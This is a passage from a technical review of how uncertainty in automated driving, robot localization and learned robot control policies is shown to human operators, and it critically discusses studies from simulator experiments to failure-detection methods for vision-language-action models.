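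The monitor achieves this by rejecting pictures and doesn't find any more people. The detector still misses about one person in six in the pictures the monitor accepts, and closer to two in seven when there is rain, snow or fog. Zimmermann and colleagues mention querying a human operator as one possible response to a rejected picture. That operator would learn that the detector has probably missed someone, but not where. This would be almost enough to diagnose the failure of a robot looking for one carton, but on a street with thirty pedestrians it would give the operator little more than a reason to slow down.

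### Can drivers spot a missing box?

If the screen outlines every detected object, an operator might notice a missed one because it lacks an outline. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *From Awareness to Intent*. Their 48 drivers all owned a car with driving automation or said they knew such systems. They sat in a moving simulator while the car drove through a town. A quarter had no special display. The second group saw coloured boxes and text labels over the objects the car had detected. The third saw the car's planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, and the fourth saw both the boxes and the path. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

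Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car gave no takeover request. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, for instance a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The only clues on the display were a missing box around the hazard, a green line running into it, or both. Wang and colleagues left out numeric confidence to avoid overloading the drivers.

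Drivers with the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where the average was 5.2 and the maximum 7. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers with both the boxes and the path, which may mean the combined display was too busy. But the four groups did not differ significantly in how often they took over in time ($\chi^2(3) = 4.88$, $p = 0.2$). Across all groups, drivers succeeded in about 85% of the recorded events. Daylight and a visible hazard made far more difference than the display.

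The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which each display raises awareness and awareness raises the chance of success. The indirect effect was significant for all three displays, and they conclude that the displays help by raising awareness. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups would be. Drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, when they knew how it had gone. Someone who has just braked in time for a pedestrian will probably say they were well aware of the scene, whatever the windscreen displayed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings.

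The experiment also doesn't show that the boxes are useless for takeovers. The researchers estimated that, with 12 drivers per display, they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The boxes also had little opportunity to help because the hazards were hidden. While a pedestrian is out of sight behind a parked vehicle, even a working detector draws no box, so the driver sees the same picture whether or not the detector is about to fail. A missing box can signal a failure only once the pedestrian steps out, when the driver can already see the pedestrian.

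Even then, a missing box can only alert a driver who has already noticed the pedestrian. Boxes draw the eye, so drivers may look last at the objects without them. Wang's drivers had some protection against this because they had practised with the display on one silent failure and then met six more in a single session. On real roads, a driver might go months without seeing a silent failure.

The trust ratings are more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those with no display, by 16 points with the path alone and 21 with the path and boxes, on a scale where the average was 46. Every rating followed an event in which the car had failed. Drivers may have valued seeing the failure coming, or the path, drawn as a smooth green line, may have made the car look competent. Drivers who saw only the boxes had no significant rise in trust, which is perhaps a point in favour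 of the plainer display.

Numeric confidence scores could not have marked a pedestrian the detector missed, but how they would have affected the driver's trust in the detector is an open question. Seeing a row of parked cars marked 97% could make a driver more confident that the detector was working, even though it had missed a person between them.

The experiment also did not test whether drivers could diagnose the failure. The simulator paused once a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, and if this happened within the event, the rest of the event was skipped. As in the heartbeat study, drivers could succeed without knowing what had failed. The combined display has enough information for them to find out, since a line running through a box suggests that the planner failed, and a line with no box suggests that the detector did. Wang and colleagues'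 measure of takeover success cannot show whether any drivers read the display this way.

### Watching a detector's errors for three days

Drivers in a simulator see such a display for about an hour. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) studied the effects over several days in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*. Fifty people in the United States watched six eight-minute videos of drives through the German city of Ulm, one each morning and evening. A neural network had coloured the vehicles blue, the pedestrians and cyclists red and the signs yellow, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether a second network predicted that they would cross.

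The researchers call this a visualization of uncertainty, but it showed no confidence figures. Viewers saw the networks' actual output, including mistakes, and had to judge its reliability from that. In this respect the study is more realistic than the simulator experiments, in which the experimenters scripted every reading.

People did notice the mistakes. One wrote that the car "missed a handful of people at a bus stop", and another that it had marked a statue as a person. Ten of the 25 people who left comments said that wrong markings undermined their trust. Nine complained of clutter or flashing, and one of these reported headaches. Some wanted the pedestrian icons removed. But flicker would have exposed the labeling problem in Tempe. A designer who smooths it away to make the display more comfortable also removes a sign that the detector's output is unstable.

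Despite the mistakes, average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale. People also felt safer, but their self-rated situation awareness didn't change. Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure gave people more realistic expectations. But everyone saw the overlays and all six rides passed without incident, so three days of uneventful driving might have raised trust even without the overlays. The networks were no more accurate on the third day than on the first, and the researchers did not compare each person's trust with the overlays' actual accuracy.

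Videos are a reasonable way to test whether people notice a missing marking when they have nothing else to do, and whether they can tolerate looking at the display for long. They can't show whether someone would look up from a tablet in time, or brake for the person at the bus stop. The study didn't test this, since its viewers were passengers in a car they could not take over. One viewer wanted to be able to take the wheel immediately, and said they would have panicked in a real car.

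## Showing localization and pose error

Unlike a detector, which can report nothing, localization software always gives a position, whether or not it is right. Drawing the estimated error around that position on the operator's map helps only if the operator knows what the outline means and the estimate accounts for whatever has gone wrong.

### From sensor readings to an ellipse

Many robots estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. The warehouse robot could predict its new position from the turning of its wheels. Wheels slip, so the uncertainty grows with every metre. The filter then corrects the prediction with a measurement, for instance by matching a laser scan of the racks to the map. In one dimension, let $x_p$ be the predicted position and $x_m$ the measured one, with standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_m$. The corrected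 position and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) are

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sigma_m^2\,x_p+\sigma_p^2\,x_m}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_p^2\,\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

The more certain source gets more weight, and the result is more certain than either source alone.

On a warehouse floor, the error can be much larger in one direction than in another. Between two long, uniform racks, a laser scan fixes the robot's position across the aisle well, but the view hardly changes as the robot moves along it. Suppose the filter ends up with a standard deviation of 0.30 m along the aisle and 0.10 m across it. The covariance matrix is then

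$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.30^2&0\\0&0.10^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}\ \text{m}^2$$

The zeros mean that knowing the error along the aisle doesn't help you estimate the error across it. If the aisle ran diagonally over the map, those entries would not be zero, and the ellipse would tilt to follow the aisle.

To draw the ellipse, the software picks a number $k$ and joins all the points that satisfy

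$$\left(\frac{x}{0.30}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y}{0.10}\right)^2=k^2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances from the estimated position along and across the aisle. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the robot is really inside the ellipse in a share $1-e^{-k^2/2}$ of cases.

| Ellipse | $k$ | Cases inside | Centre to end | Centre to side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1 | 39% | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
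| Two standard deviations | 2 | 86% | 0.60 m | 0.20 m |
| 95% | 2.45 | 95% | 0.73 m | 0.24 m |

The 39% is lower than the familiar 68% for one standard deviation because the 68% applies to error in a single direction, while a robot inside the ellipse must have small errors in both directions at once.

An ellipse without a label is therefore ambiguous. One that reaches 0.30 m from its centre could be a one-standard-deviation ellipse for this robot or a 95% ellipse for a robot that is more than twice as accurate. In the fault described earlier, the robot parked 0.4 m too far along the aisle and looked at the wrong carton. It was outside the smallest ellipse in the table but well inside the largest. An operator who thought the robot had to be inside the smallest ellipse would rule out the actual fault.

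Even a correctly labelled ellipse wouldn't show which carton the robot is facing. The 95% ellipse is almost 1.5 m long and a carton is about 0.4 m wide, so the robot's position estimate is off by more than half a carton's width about half the time. The ellipse would at least give the operator a reason to read the label on the carton before doing anything else.

### The pose of an object

To grasp an object, the robot needs to know the object's orientation as well as its position. Together these make up the object's pose, which takes six numbers to describe, plus a six-by-six covariance matrix to describe their uncertainty.

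Vyas (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Aided Robot Teleoperation System*, traces the sources of error in a remotely controlled rover with a camera on one arm and a gripper on the other. The camera finds the object's pose relative to itself. To direct the gripper, the software must convert that pose through the camera mount, the joints of the camera arm, the distance between the bases of the two arms, and the joints of the gripper arm. Each step adds error. Vyas models the steps separately, combines their covariances, and checks the total against simulations and measurements.

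If the camera mount is off by just one degree, an object 1 m away appears about 17 mm from its true place, and one 2 m away about 35 mm. A loose bracket can therefore make the ellipse around a carton large even when the detector is working perfectly. The operator would know that the grasp is risky but not which part is causing the error.

### When the ellipse is too small

A filter can only account for errors that its designers modeled. Suppose the parked robot takes 100 laser scans, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If the filter treats their errors as independent, it will report a standard deviation of 0.01 m. But if somebody has moved the rack by 0.05 m since the robot made its map, all 100 scans share that error, and averaging them doesn't remove it. The filter is then overconfident, meaning its real errors are larger than its covariance implies.

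Engineers check for this with the normalized estimation error squared, or NEES. They measure the robot's true position $\mathbf{x}$ by some independent means, such as surveyed floor markers, and compare it with the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the stated covariance $P$:

$$\varepsilon=(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})^{\top}P^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

If the covariance is right, $\varepsilon$ averages 2 for a position on a floor, because the position has two dimensions. In 95% of tests with 50 independent runs, the average should fall between about 1.5 and 2.6. A higher average suggests that the ellipses are too small, and a lower one suggests that they are too large. In the example, an error of 0.4 m along the aisle gives $\varepsilon=(0.4/0.30)^2\approx1.8$, which is unremarkable. If the filter had reported a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the same error would give $\varepsilon=64$.

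Normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is a calibration check for the test hall. An operator can't calculate it at takeover because nobody knows the robot's true position then. Software can run a related test live by comparing each new measurement with the filter's prediction. This test catches sensor readings that disagree with each other, but it misses cases where they all agree on the wrong position.

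Racks that look alike can cause this. If someone restarts the robot in one aisle and its scan happens to fit the next aisle slightly better, the screen shows a neat ellipse in that next aisle, 3 m from the robot. The covariance describes the likely errors around the match that the software chose, not the chance that the match is wrong. If the standard deviation across the aisle is 0.10 m, this run has an $\varepsilon$ of 900, which adds 18 to the average of 50 runs. The test would therefore expose the problem, but only if the engineers thought to restart the robot among identical racks.

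Some localization methods keep several candidate positions instead of one. Reducing them to a single ellipse can mislead the operator. If the robot is equally likely to be in either of two neighboring aisles, the average position is inside the rack between them. Drawing two outlines, each labeled with its probability, would be better.

The operator can also check the position by eye, by laying the live laser scan over the map. If the robot is where the software places it, the racks in the scan line up with those on the map. If the end of a rack in the scan is 0.4 m from its end on the map, the position is wrong by about 0.4 m, and the operator can drag the robot's symbol until the two match. This check doesn't require understanding probability, but it can fail in the same situations as the software that matches scans to the map. In the middle of a long aisle, the scan fits equally well 0.4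 m further along, and it may fit perfectly in the wrong aisle. The operator then needs something that differs from place to place, such as an aisle number in the camera image.

### The Royal Majesty

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had most of these problems at the same time before it ran aground near Nantucket Island on the evening of 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, and it was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the GPS antenna, whose cable had come loose about an hour after the ship left Bermuda the previous day.

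Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for sideways drift, and wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then showing the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on a screen 3 inches high. But the screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark, so the main console switched from satellite to dead-reckoned positions with no visible change. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them before the grounding.

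The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 m. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they drifted together and the alarm did not sound. In earlier GPS trouble, the position had jumped about and usually set off this alarm. The NTSB thinks the officers had come to rely on it and no longer watched the receiver itself.

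An uncertainty ellipse on the main console probably would not have helped. The console treated the incoming positions as satellite fixes, which were good to about 100 m, so it would have drawn a tiny ellipse. An ellipse based on dead reckoning would have had to grow all day, since the ship drifted about half a mile an hour on average. To draw that ellipse, the console needed data on the source of its positions. A robot's display should therefore show the source of the position and the age of the last real measurement beside the ellipse, for instance "wheels only, last scan match 40 s ago".

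The crew had ways to check the position but used them poorly. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but copied it from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately compared them during the voyage.

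Their radar screen also showed the planned route and the buoys over the radar picture, much like a robot's live scan drawn over a map. Early that evening the chief officer saw a radar target just where the map showed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. It lined up with the map by coincidence, as a robot's scan can match the wrong aisle, and the glare of the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye.

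The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the second buoy but told the captain that he had. He did not act when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. According to the NTSB, if he had set the radar to its 12-mile range instead of 6, he would have seen the island and noticed that the radar picture did not match the map. The investigators blame the officers' reliance on the automation, the second officer's inaction, and poor training and design, so we can't tell from this accident how much a plainer warning would have helped. But a continuous alarm in the first hour would have alerted the crew long before they came to the buoys.

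### Reading discs and fuzzy regions

Phone maps use a simpler version of the ellipse, a blue disc around the user's position. In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues tested how students read such discs in two experiments, with 85 and 52 participants. Some discs had a sharp edge and an even colour, and others faded outwards from a dark centre. The students clicked on the map where they thought they were.

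With a single disc, most students said they aimed for the centre. In the second experiment, their clicks landed closer to it on the faded disc (a typical error of 9.3 pixels) than on the sharp one (13.7 pixels), probably just because the faded disc has a dark spot in the middle that is easier to hit. The centre was also the right answer, so the result doesn't show that people ignore the rest of the disc.

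In another task the students saw two discs of different sizes, described as coming from two phones in the same place. Almost half of the participants in the two experiments chose a point between the discs but nearer the smaller one. This is roughly what a Kalman filter does when it combines two sources, and five students came close to the exact weights. Another 23% chose the midpoint regardless of size, and 7% chose the centre of the smaller disc. Having taken statistics courses made no significant difference. Hegarty and colleagues reasonably conclude that people without special training have some intuitive grasp of uncertainty.

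That same intuition could mislead the operator of a robot that may be in either of two aisles. The phones gave two estimates of one place, as stated in the instructions. Two outlines in neighbouring aisles mark alternative positions, and a point between them is inside the rack. An operator used to phone maps might still think the robot is between them. Putting the word "or" between the outlines might prevent this, but someone would need to test it.

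The faded discs did worse when people had to compare two of them. In the second experiment, each student's clicks in the two-disc task varied by 22.7 pixels on average with faded discs and 13.1 with sharp ones. Students sometimes mistook one of two equal faded discs for the smaller because neither had an edge to measure by. So it may be better to use a fuzzy region for a single estimate and a sharp outline for a comparison. *Visualizing Location Uncertainty on Mobile Devices* (Ranasinghe, Krukar and Kray, 2018) also cites an earlier study of theirs, in which the type of drawing changed how uncertain a location seemed to 32 people in Germany.

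Hegarty and colleagues also accidentally illustrate the labelling problem. They describe the edge of their sharp disc as a 95% limit and place it two standard deviations from the centre. If they mean the standard deviation along each axis, the disc contains only about 86% of cases.

All of this evidence comes from people, mostly students with no time limit, who looked at phone-style maps and guessed where they were. The warehouse operator instead has to decide whether the robot could be far enough from its displayed position to explain what the camera shows, and that depends more on the edge of the region than on its centre.

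### SPIRIT: switching the assistance off

The robot can respond to the pose error itself instead of leaving that to the operator. In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) built such a system at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, for a robot arm that hangs from a crane on a platform steadied by propellers. It is meant for jobs such as closing valves on industrial pipes. A remote operator moves a second arm by hand, and the hanging arm follows.

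To help with the grasp, the robot works out the pose of the valve. A neural network aligns the points measured by a 3D sensor with a stored 3D model of the site. A statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the covariance of the result, which rises when the input differs from the training examples. The software then calculates a force $F_a$ that pulls the arm towards the valve, and combines it with the force $F_h$ that the operator commands:

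$$F=\alpha F_h+(1-\alpha)F_a,\qquad \alpha=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)>\beta\\ \tfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The trace of the covariance matrix, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances on its diagonal. While the trace stays below the threshold $\beta$, the operator and the software share control equally. When it exceeds $\beta$, the guidance stops and the operator has full control through haptic teleoperation, which is remote control with forces fed back to the hand. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ at the upper limit of the trace in data from normal operation.

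The trace is simple, but it discards the shape of the ellipse. The warehouse robot's covariance has a trace of 0.10 m². A robot with a standard deviation of 0.22 m in every direction on the floor would have about the same trace, but it would be more than twice as uncertain across the aisle. For a full pose, the trace also adds squared distances to squared angles, so its value depends on the units. A threshold taken from normal operation can still catch gross failures, but it can't distinguish an error that would spoil the grasp from one in a direction that hardly matters.

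The operator wears a mixed-reality headset that shows live camera images, a 3D view of the robot and its surroundings, the current level of uncertainty and the share of control. There are also sound cues. The operator feels the guidance through the hand-held arm as a pull towards the valve, which stops when the software switches the guidance off. A foot pedal lets the operator overrule the software in either direction.

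Lee and colleagues tested the system on 15 people with little or no experience of remote control or mixed reality. Participants had to grasp the valve without seeing the robot directly. In one part of the study, perception worked normally and each participant tried three versions in random order.

| Measure | Video on a monitor, no force feedback | Headset and force feedback | Full system with guidance |
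|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Mean time | 160 s | 149 s | 62 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 11.6 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 51 | 53 | 71 |

Most of the improvement came with the guidance. The headset and force feedback on their own saved 11 seconds on average, which is small compared with the variation between people.

In the other part, the researchers made perception fail. The full system turned the guidance off, and all the participants still grasped the valve, in 78 seconds on average. In a version that ignored uncertainty and kept the guidance on, only 40% succeeded, and the average time was 335 seconds. However, the two versions did not face the same failure. The researchers added noise to the full system's sensor data, but in the other version they shook the guidance back and forth by 0.1 m ten times a second, because a real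 failure might have broken the robot. Lee and colleagues point out that a real failure could be worse. It could also be harder to notice, since a steady pull towards the wrong spot feels much like good guidance.

The study doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the switching, because no two versions differed only in whether the operator could see the uncertainty. A participant could have ignored the reading and still succeeded, since the software removed the bad guidance automatically. To find out what the display contributes, the researchers would have needed one group with automatic switching and no reading, and another with the reading and only the foot pedal. They also don't report how often participants used the pedal, which might have shown whether people acted on what they saw.

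The questionnaire gives only indirect evidence. On an eight-point scale, participants rated the force feedback 6.3 and the headset 6.8 for helping them stay aware of the robot. Lee and colleagues take this as support for the way the interface conveys the robot's confidence. But the questions mentioned shifts of authority and not uncertainty, so participants may have been rating how clearly they could tell who was in control. The questionnaire also didn't ask them what had gone wrong with perception.

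Switching the guidance off lets the operator finish the grasp without diagnosing anything. It works only if a person can do the job by hand, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and only if the covariance rises when the pose is wrong. They showed that it rises with artificial noise, including in demonstrations where they introduced the failure without telling the operator, but they have not yet shown this for failures that arise naturally. The participants also had their hands on the controls all along, unlike someone who is interrupted during another task by a takeover request.

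For the warehouse robot, switching alone would leave a position error uncorrected after a successful pick, just as outlining the carton would.

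## Uncertainty estimates from learned control policies

An engineer can use floor markers to measure the error in a robot's position as a distance. A learned policy, however, outputs movements, and several different movements may be right, so researchers can't check its output against a single true value. They have therefore estimated the policy's uncertainty in several ways, and a high reading means something different to the operator in each case.

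### What "the policy is uncertain" can mean

Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which are learned policies built on a vision-language model and trained to output robot actions. The model takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, and produces a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Each movement is typically seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it.

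| What the software measures | What a high value tells the operator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among actions sampled from one policy | The policy has several movements to choose from | Several good grasps also produce spread |
| Disagreement between versions of the policy | The training data did not settle what to do here | All the versions can make the same mistake |
| Token entropy, the spread of probability over the options for one movement | No option is a clear favourite | Again, several options may be good |
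| Distance of the input from the training data | Something in the scene, the instruction or the robot's state is new | New things are often harmless |
| Predicted chance of failure | Runs that resembled this one tended to fail | New kinds of failure may not resemble old ones |

The spread among sampled actions is the easiest of these estimates to misread. Many recent policies generate actions by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plausible action chunk in about ten small steps. Different random numbers can lead to different chunks. If the people who trained the warehouse robot gripped some cartons from the left and others from the right, its samples will split between the two. The spread is then large even though either grasp would work, and an operator called in to look would find nothing wrong.

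The opposite can also happen. If every sample heads for the same wrong place, the spread is small and the operator gets no warning.

### Comparing versions of a policy

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of the same policy to distinguish uncertainty due to missing experience from uncertainty due to having several good grasps to choose from. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, then give both versions the same observation and random numbers.

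The first version turns the random numbers into an action chunk. At each of the ten steps, the software also asks which way the second version would have pushed the half-finished chunk. Write $x_s$ for the half-finished chunk at stage $s$, which runs from 0 to 1, and $v^1$ and $v^2$ for the pushes from the two versions. The disagreement is

$$d_{12}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\ell=0}^{9}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\bigl\|v^{1}(x_{s_\ell})-v^{2}(x_{s_\ell})\bigr\|^2,\qquad s_\ell=\frac{\ell}{10}$$

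The software repeats this with the roles swapped and averages the results over a few random starts. The weight $s/(1-s)$ comes from a proof that, for ideal models, a sum of this form equals a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight makes late disagreements count most, since it is 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step.

If both versions of the policy have learned to grip from either the left or the right, they adjust the same partly generated action chunk in the same direction, and their disagreement stays small. The disagreement grows where the training data did not determine the adjustment, as might happen with the padded wrap.

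Römer and colleagues tested this as a failure alarm in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm that moved bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. They set the alarm threshold using only successful runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm, was 72%, 8 points above the best competing method. On the real arm it was 73%.

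The alarm stayed silent in 81% of successful runs, so an operator would see a false alarm in about one successful run in five. If the 81% covers the same runs as the 72%, the method caught about 63% of failures, and an operator would get no alarm in the rest. This may be good enough for deciding which camera to open first, but the absence of an alarm would be poor evidence that a run is going well.

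Running the second version on the real arm also added 89 milliseconds to each round of planning, making it about 50% longer than with the policy alone. Four versions raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. However many versions there are, they all descend from one pretrained policy and use the same data, so they can make the same mistake. Young proved that disagreement between versions can also vanish while the real uncertainty remains.

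Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid training a second version. They copy the policy four times and add a small random change to some of the weights in each copy:

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)}\bigl(B^{(k)}\bigr)^{\top}$$

$W_0$ is an original weight matrix with $d$ inputs, $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The narrow matrices save memory. Each copy keeps its change for the whole run, and only the original policy moves the robot. Small changes to the weights shouldn't matter much where training has firmly fixed the policy's behaviour. All five versions start from the same random numbers, and the software measures how much their planned movements vary. It averages this variation over the last five rounds of planning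 and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The test covered 6,000 simulated runs in which objects had moved, the scenery had changed or objects looked different. Lee and Har report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing would give 0.5. Their method averaged 0.866, against 0.814 for the plain spread of sampled actions, and scored higher in all 12 groups of tasks.

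The paper's results on sampled spread are mixed. The finding above seems to confirm that it is the wrong thing to measure, but another method that uses only samples from one policy did well. Action-chunk entropy, which measures how widely the planned gripper positions scatter, averaged 0.843 and beat the perturbation method in six of the 12 groups. Sampled spread can evidently track failure even though, in theory, it mixes harmless choices with ignorance. One likely reason is that a policy's samples also scatter more in situations that are new to it.

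On a real arm, Lee and Har trained the policy to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Their method had an AUROC of 0.862 on 30 successes and 20 failures. A detector of unfamiliar inputs did better, at 0.948, perhaps because the robot had only one task and only the cup changed. The method also depends heavily on $\sigma$. They used 0.6 in simulation, but on the real arm 0.1 was best and 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Choosing $\sigma$ took 30 labelled runs on the real arm, ten of them failures, although they call the method training-free.

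Neither alarm comes especially early. In the simulated runs where the perturbation method caught a failure, it did so about 56% of the way through on average. In one run, the robot picked up a bowl and took it to where the plate had been during training. The score crossed the threshold before the robot put the bowl down in the wrong place. An operator would have known that something was wrong but would still have had to work out from the picture that the plate had moved.

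### When the trend matters more than the level

A rise or fall in estimated uncertainty may be more useful than a high value. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used five networks to control a surgical robot that pulls a piece of tissue into a target shape. When the networks' disagreement suggested a problem, the robot prompted a person to take over and finish by remote control.

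The amount of disagreement was a weak sign of failure because its values overlapped heavily between good and bad trials. The change in disagreement from the first step to the second separated good trials from bad ones far better. In 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue, the robot would have failed 21 times on its own. It asked for help when the change in position disagreement crossed a threshold, which happened in 19 of those 21 trials and in 4 of the 19 trials where it didn't need help.

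Thompson and colleagues report that 95% of trials succeeded with the system and 47.5% without it. The 95% includes trials that a person completed, so it shows that the robot asked for help at the right times and that a person could finish the task. As with SPIRIT's switching, nobody had to diagnose anything. But the result suggests that showing only the current level of disagreement may leave out the informative part. A line graph of the recent trend, like the one pilots had in the icing study, may be a better model than a single number.

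### Unfamiliar inputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is cheaper still. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, add small estimators, called heads, to a finished policy without changing it. A head reads the numbers that the policy computes internally for an observation and compares them with those for the training demonstrations. Let $k(z,z')$ be a similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The head reports

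$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where $Z$ holds the training inputs, $K_{ZZ}$ their similarities to each other, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single training example and a negligible $\lambda$, this reduces to $1-k^2$. A carton identical to the example scores 0, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and one with nothing in common scores 1. No record of successes or failures goes into the calculation.

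In simulation, the heads matched the two-version method at ranking tasks by how often the policy failed them. The faster head took 0.8 minutes of computing to score 500 starting situations, while the two-version method took 38.8 minutes.

Keller and colleagues then found that it is easy to do well on this ranking. The number of demonstrations the policy had trained on for each task tracked success at least as well as any of the uncertainty estimates. A good ranking may therefore show only that the software can distinguish practised tasks from unpractised ones.

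An operator overseeing a warehouse robot that picks cartons all day usually needs to know which pick will go wrong. Within a single task, the best head reached an AUROC of only 0.61, and the two-version method reached 0.55. This is partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated runs of the same starting situation, which can't be predicted from the first picture. All these scores were based on the starting picture, so monitoring during the run might do better.

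The scores also improved when the researchers introduced disturbances, such as blacking out the wrist camera, rewording instructions and dimming the lights. Within each task, the best head reached 0.79 and the two-version method 0.75. This is encouraging for faults like the padded wrap, but the researchers chose the disturbances, and real ones may be subtler.

### Predicting failure directly

The operator wants to know whether the robot is about to fail, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for that. A detector can learn to predict failure from past runs. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this, according to Römer and colleagues, by training a small classifier on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which differ between successful and failed runs across tasks.

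The classifier needs labelled failures to train on. A warehouse that already records its dropped cartons may have plenty, but collecting failures on purpose can be slow and dangerous. Lee and Har add that the collected failures may not include those that appear only after deployment.

Operators can act more easily on a predicted chance of failure than on a disagreement score in arbitrary units, if the prediction is calibrated. But the predicted chance is less helpful for diagnosing the cause. If glare and padded wrap both led to dropped cartons in the past, either can produce the same high probability of failure.

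### Why averages hide short spikes

Whatever uncertainty estimate a policy produces, the software has to turn a stream of readings into something the operator can use. Averaging the readings over the whole run can hide the ones that should warn the operator.

The effect is easiest to see with token entropy. Some policies choose each of the seven numbers from a fixed list. OpenVLA, for example, has 256 options for each and gives every option a probability $p_v$. The entropy is

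$$H=-\sum_{v=1}^{256}p_v\log p_v$$

Entropy, in nats, is 0 if one option has all the probability, about 0.2 if two options have 95% and 5%, and about 2 if seven options are equally likely.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes a pick in 200 steps. The entropy is 0.2 for 190 of them, but for 10 consecutive steps, as the gripper closes, it is 2.0. The average is

$$\frac{190\times0.2+10\times2.0}{200}=0.29$$

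A second pick with a steady entropy of 0.3 has a higher average, although nothing happened in it. If the software instead uses the highest average over any 10-step stretch, the first pick scores 2.0 and the second 0.3.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call this the averaging trap and measure it on OpenVLA in simulation. On ten long tasks, entropy averaged over the whole run had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Using only the 70-step stretch with the highest entropy raised the AUROC to 0.699.

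The 10-step stretch in the example makes the method look better than it is, though. Successful runs also have brief spikes while the robot handles an object, and in the experiments the single highest reading did worse than the average. Stretches of 10 steps did worse than stretches of 50 to 90 steps, or roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. With a 70-step stretch, the first pick in the example would read 0.46, which still stands out from 0.3, but the gauge would react much less sharply to the half-second when the gripper closed.

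Tang and colleagues also gave different weight to moments when the commanded movement switched direction, on the theory that shaking precedes failure, and tuned a separate weight for each of the seven numbers. Together these changes raised the AUROC on the long tasks to 0.838. The theory about shaking looks doubtful, since in two of the four sets of tasks the tuning instead gave almost all the weight to steady moments. The tuning also needs labelled failures, and weights tuned on a different set of tasks reached only 0.715 on the long ones. The longer averaging window has firmer support, because it helped on all four sets.

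### Tracing uncertainty to a camera, an instruction or a movement

An operator can learn from a single uncertainty value for the policy, however well computed, that the robot may fail, but not why. Keller and colleagues come closest to narrowing down the cause. They attach a separate head to each input: the workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction, and the robot's reported state. They then disturb one thing at a time. The table gives some of the AUROC values for distinguishing disturbed starting situations from normal ones.

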